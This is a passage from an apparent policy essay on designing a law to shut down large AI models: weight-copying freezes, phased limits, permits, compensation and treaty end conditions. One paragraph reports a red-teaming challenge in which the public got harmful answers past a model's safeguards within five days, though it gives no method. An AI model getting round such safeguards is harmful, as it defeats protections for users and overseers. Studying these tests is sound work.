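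New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. The government bought the guns back for up to 95 percent of their base price, and anyone who kept one after the amnesty risked five years in prison. Because the country had no register of most guns, nobody knows what share the buy-back collected. The same uncertainty would apply to downloaded models. Paying for each copy would also encourage people to make more copies, and a seller could keep one.

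### What a shutdown law could borrow

The law could take effect in two stages. New Zealand restricted sales of semi-automatic guns six days after the Christchurch attack, weeks before parliament passed the ban, to stop people from stockpiling them. For AI, a freeze on copying and publishing weights could start on the day the government announced the law, and the ban on operation could follow some months later. Without the freeze, a developer could publish a model's weights before the ban took effect, and they could never be recalled.

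Introducing the limit in stages would reduce the disruption. The Montreal Protocol first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs, and its members moved to a full phase-out as substitutes improved. An AI law could first ban models above a trillion parameters, whose customers have alternatives, and lower the limit only if regulators found evidence that smaller models were dangerous. This would be too slow for anyone who expects a catastrophe soon, and small models would keep getting more capable.

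Exemptions work best when they set a quantity and an expiry date. Members of the Montreal Protocol approved CFCs for asthma inhalers in fixed yearly amounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection. A shutdown law could similarly offer one-year permits, renewable only after an inspection, that let a named safety laboratory or cyber-defence team run a banned model on a set number of servers.

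Even if courts don't require compensation, paying some would give companies less reason to hide copies or fight the law. Buying out OpenAI and Anthropic at the valuations they were seeking would cost $2.65 trillion, about a twelfth of what the US economy produces in a year. A cheaper scheme could repay part of a banned model's training cost and the cost of cancelling chip leases, and reclaim the money if a hidden copy turned up. People who had downloaded a model for free would need only an amnesty period in which to delete it. Sealing the developer's own copy instead of deleting it would also reduce the compensation needed, since the loss would not be permanent.

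### When would the ban end?

Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none contained criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Most only cover how a single country can leave. Finke assumes a cap on training compute, agreed by NATO countries and China, and looks for conditions under which they could raise it. In order of importance, a condition should track the real danger, respect national sovereignty, be easy to verify and have precedents.

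No condition does well on all four. Everyone can verify that a fixed end date has arrived, but the danger may be no smaller by then. Progress in safety research is a more accurate condition, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers past a model's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limit too early.

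Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. This favours opponents of the cap, who could refuse to agree and wait for the agreement to expire. The treaty in the Campaign for AI Safety's competition brief had the opposite bias. It would last until everyone agreed that it was safe to resume, so a single country could keep the ban in force forever.

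Finke chose a four-month notice period because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre in that time. An operating ban would need different terms, because a country leaving it could restart a sealed model within a day or so. The notice period would protect the other countries only if they held part of the model's encryption key until the period ended.

It would also be harder to tell when an operating ban could safely end. Finke suggests that a lack of AI incidents would be weak evidence for relaxing the cap, but assumes that existing models stay in use. If the large models were shut down, a year without incidents would provide no evidence about them, and researchers could not test new safety methods on them. Without an exemption for supervised research, the ban might continue for years because nobody could collect the evidence needed to lift it.
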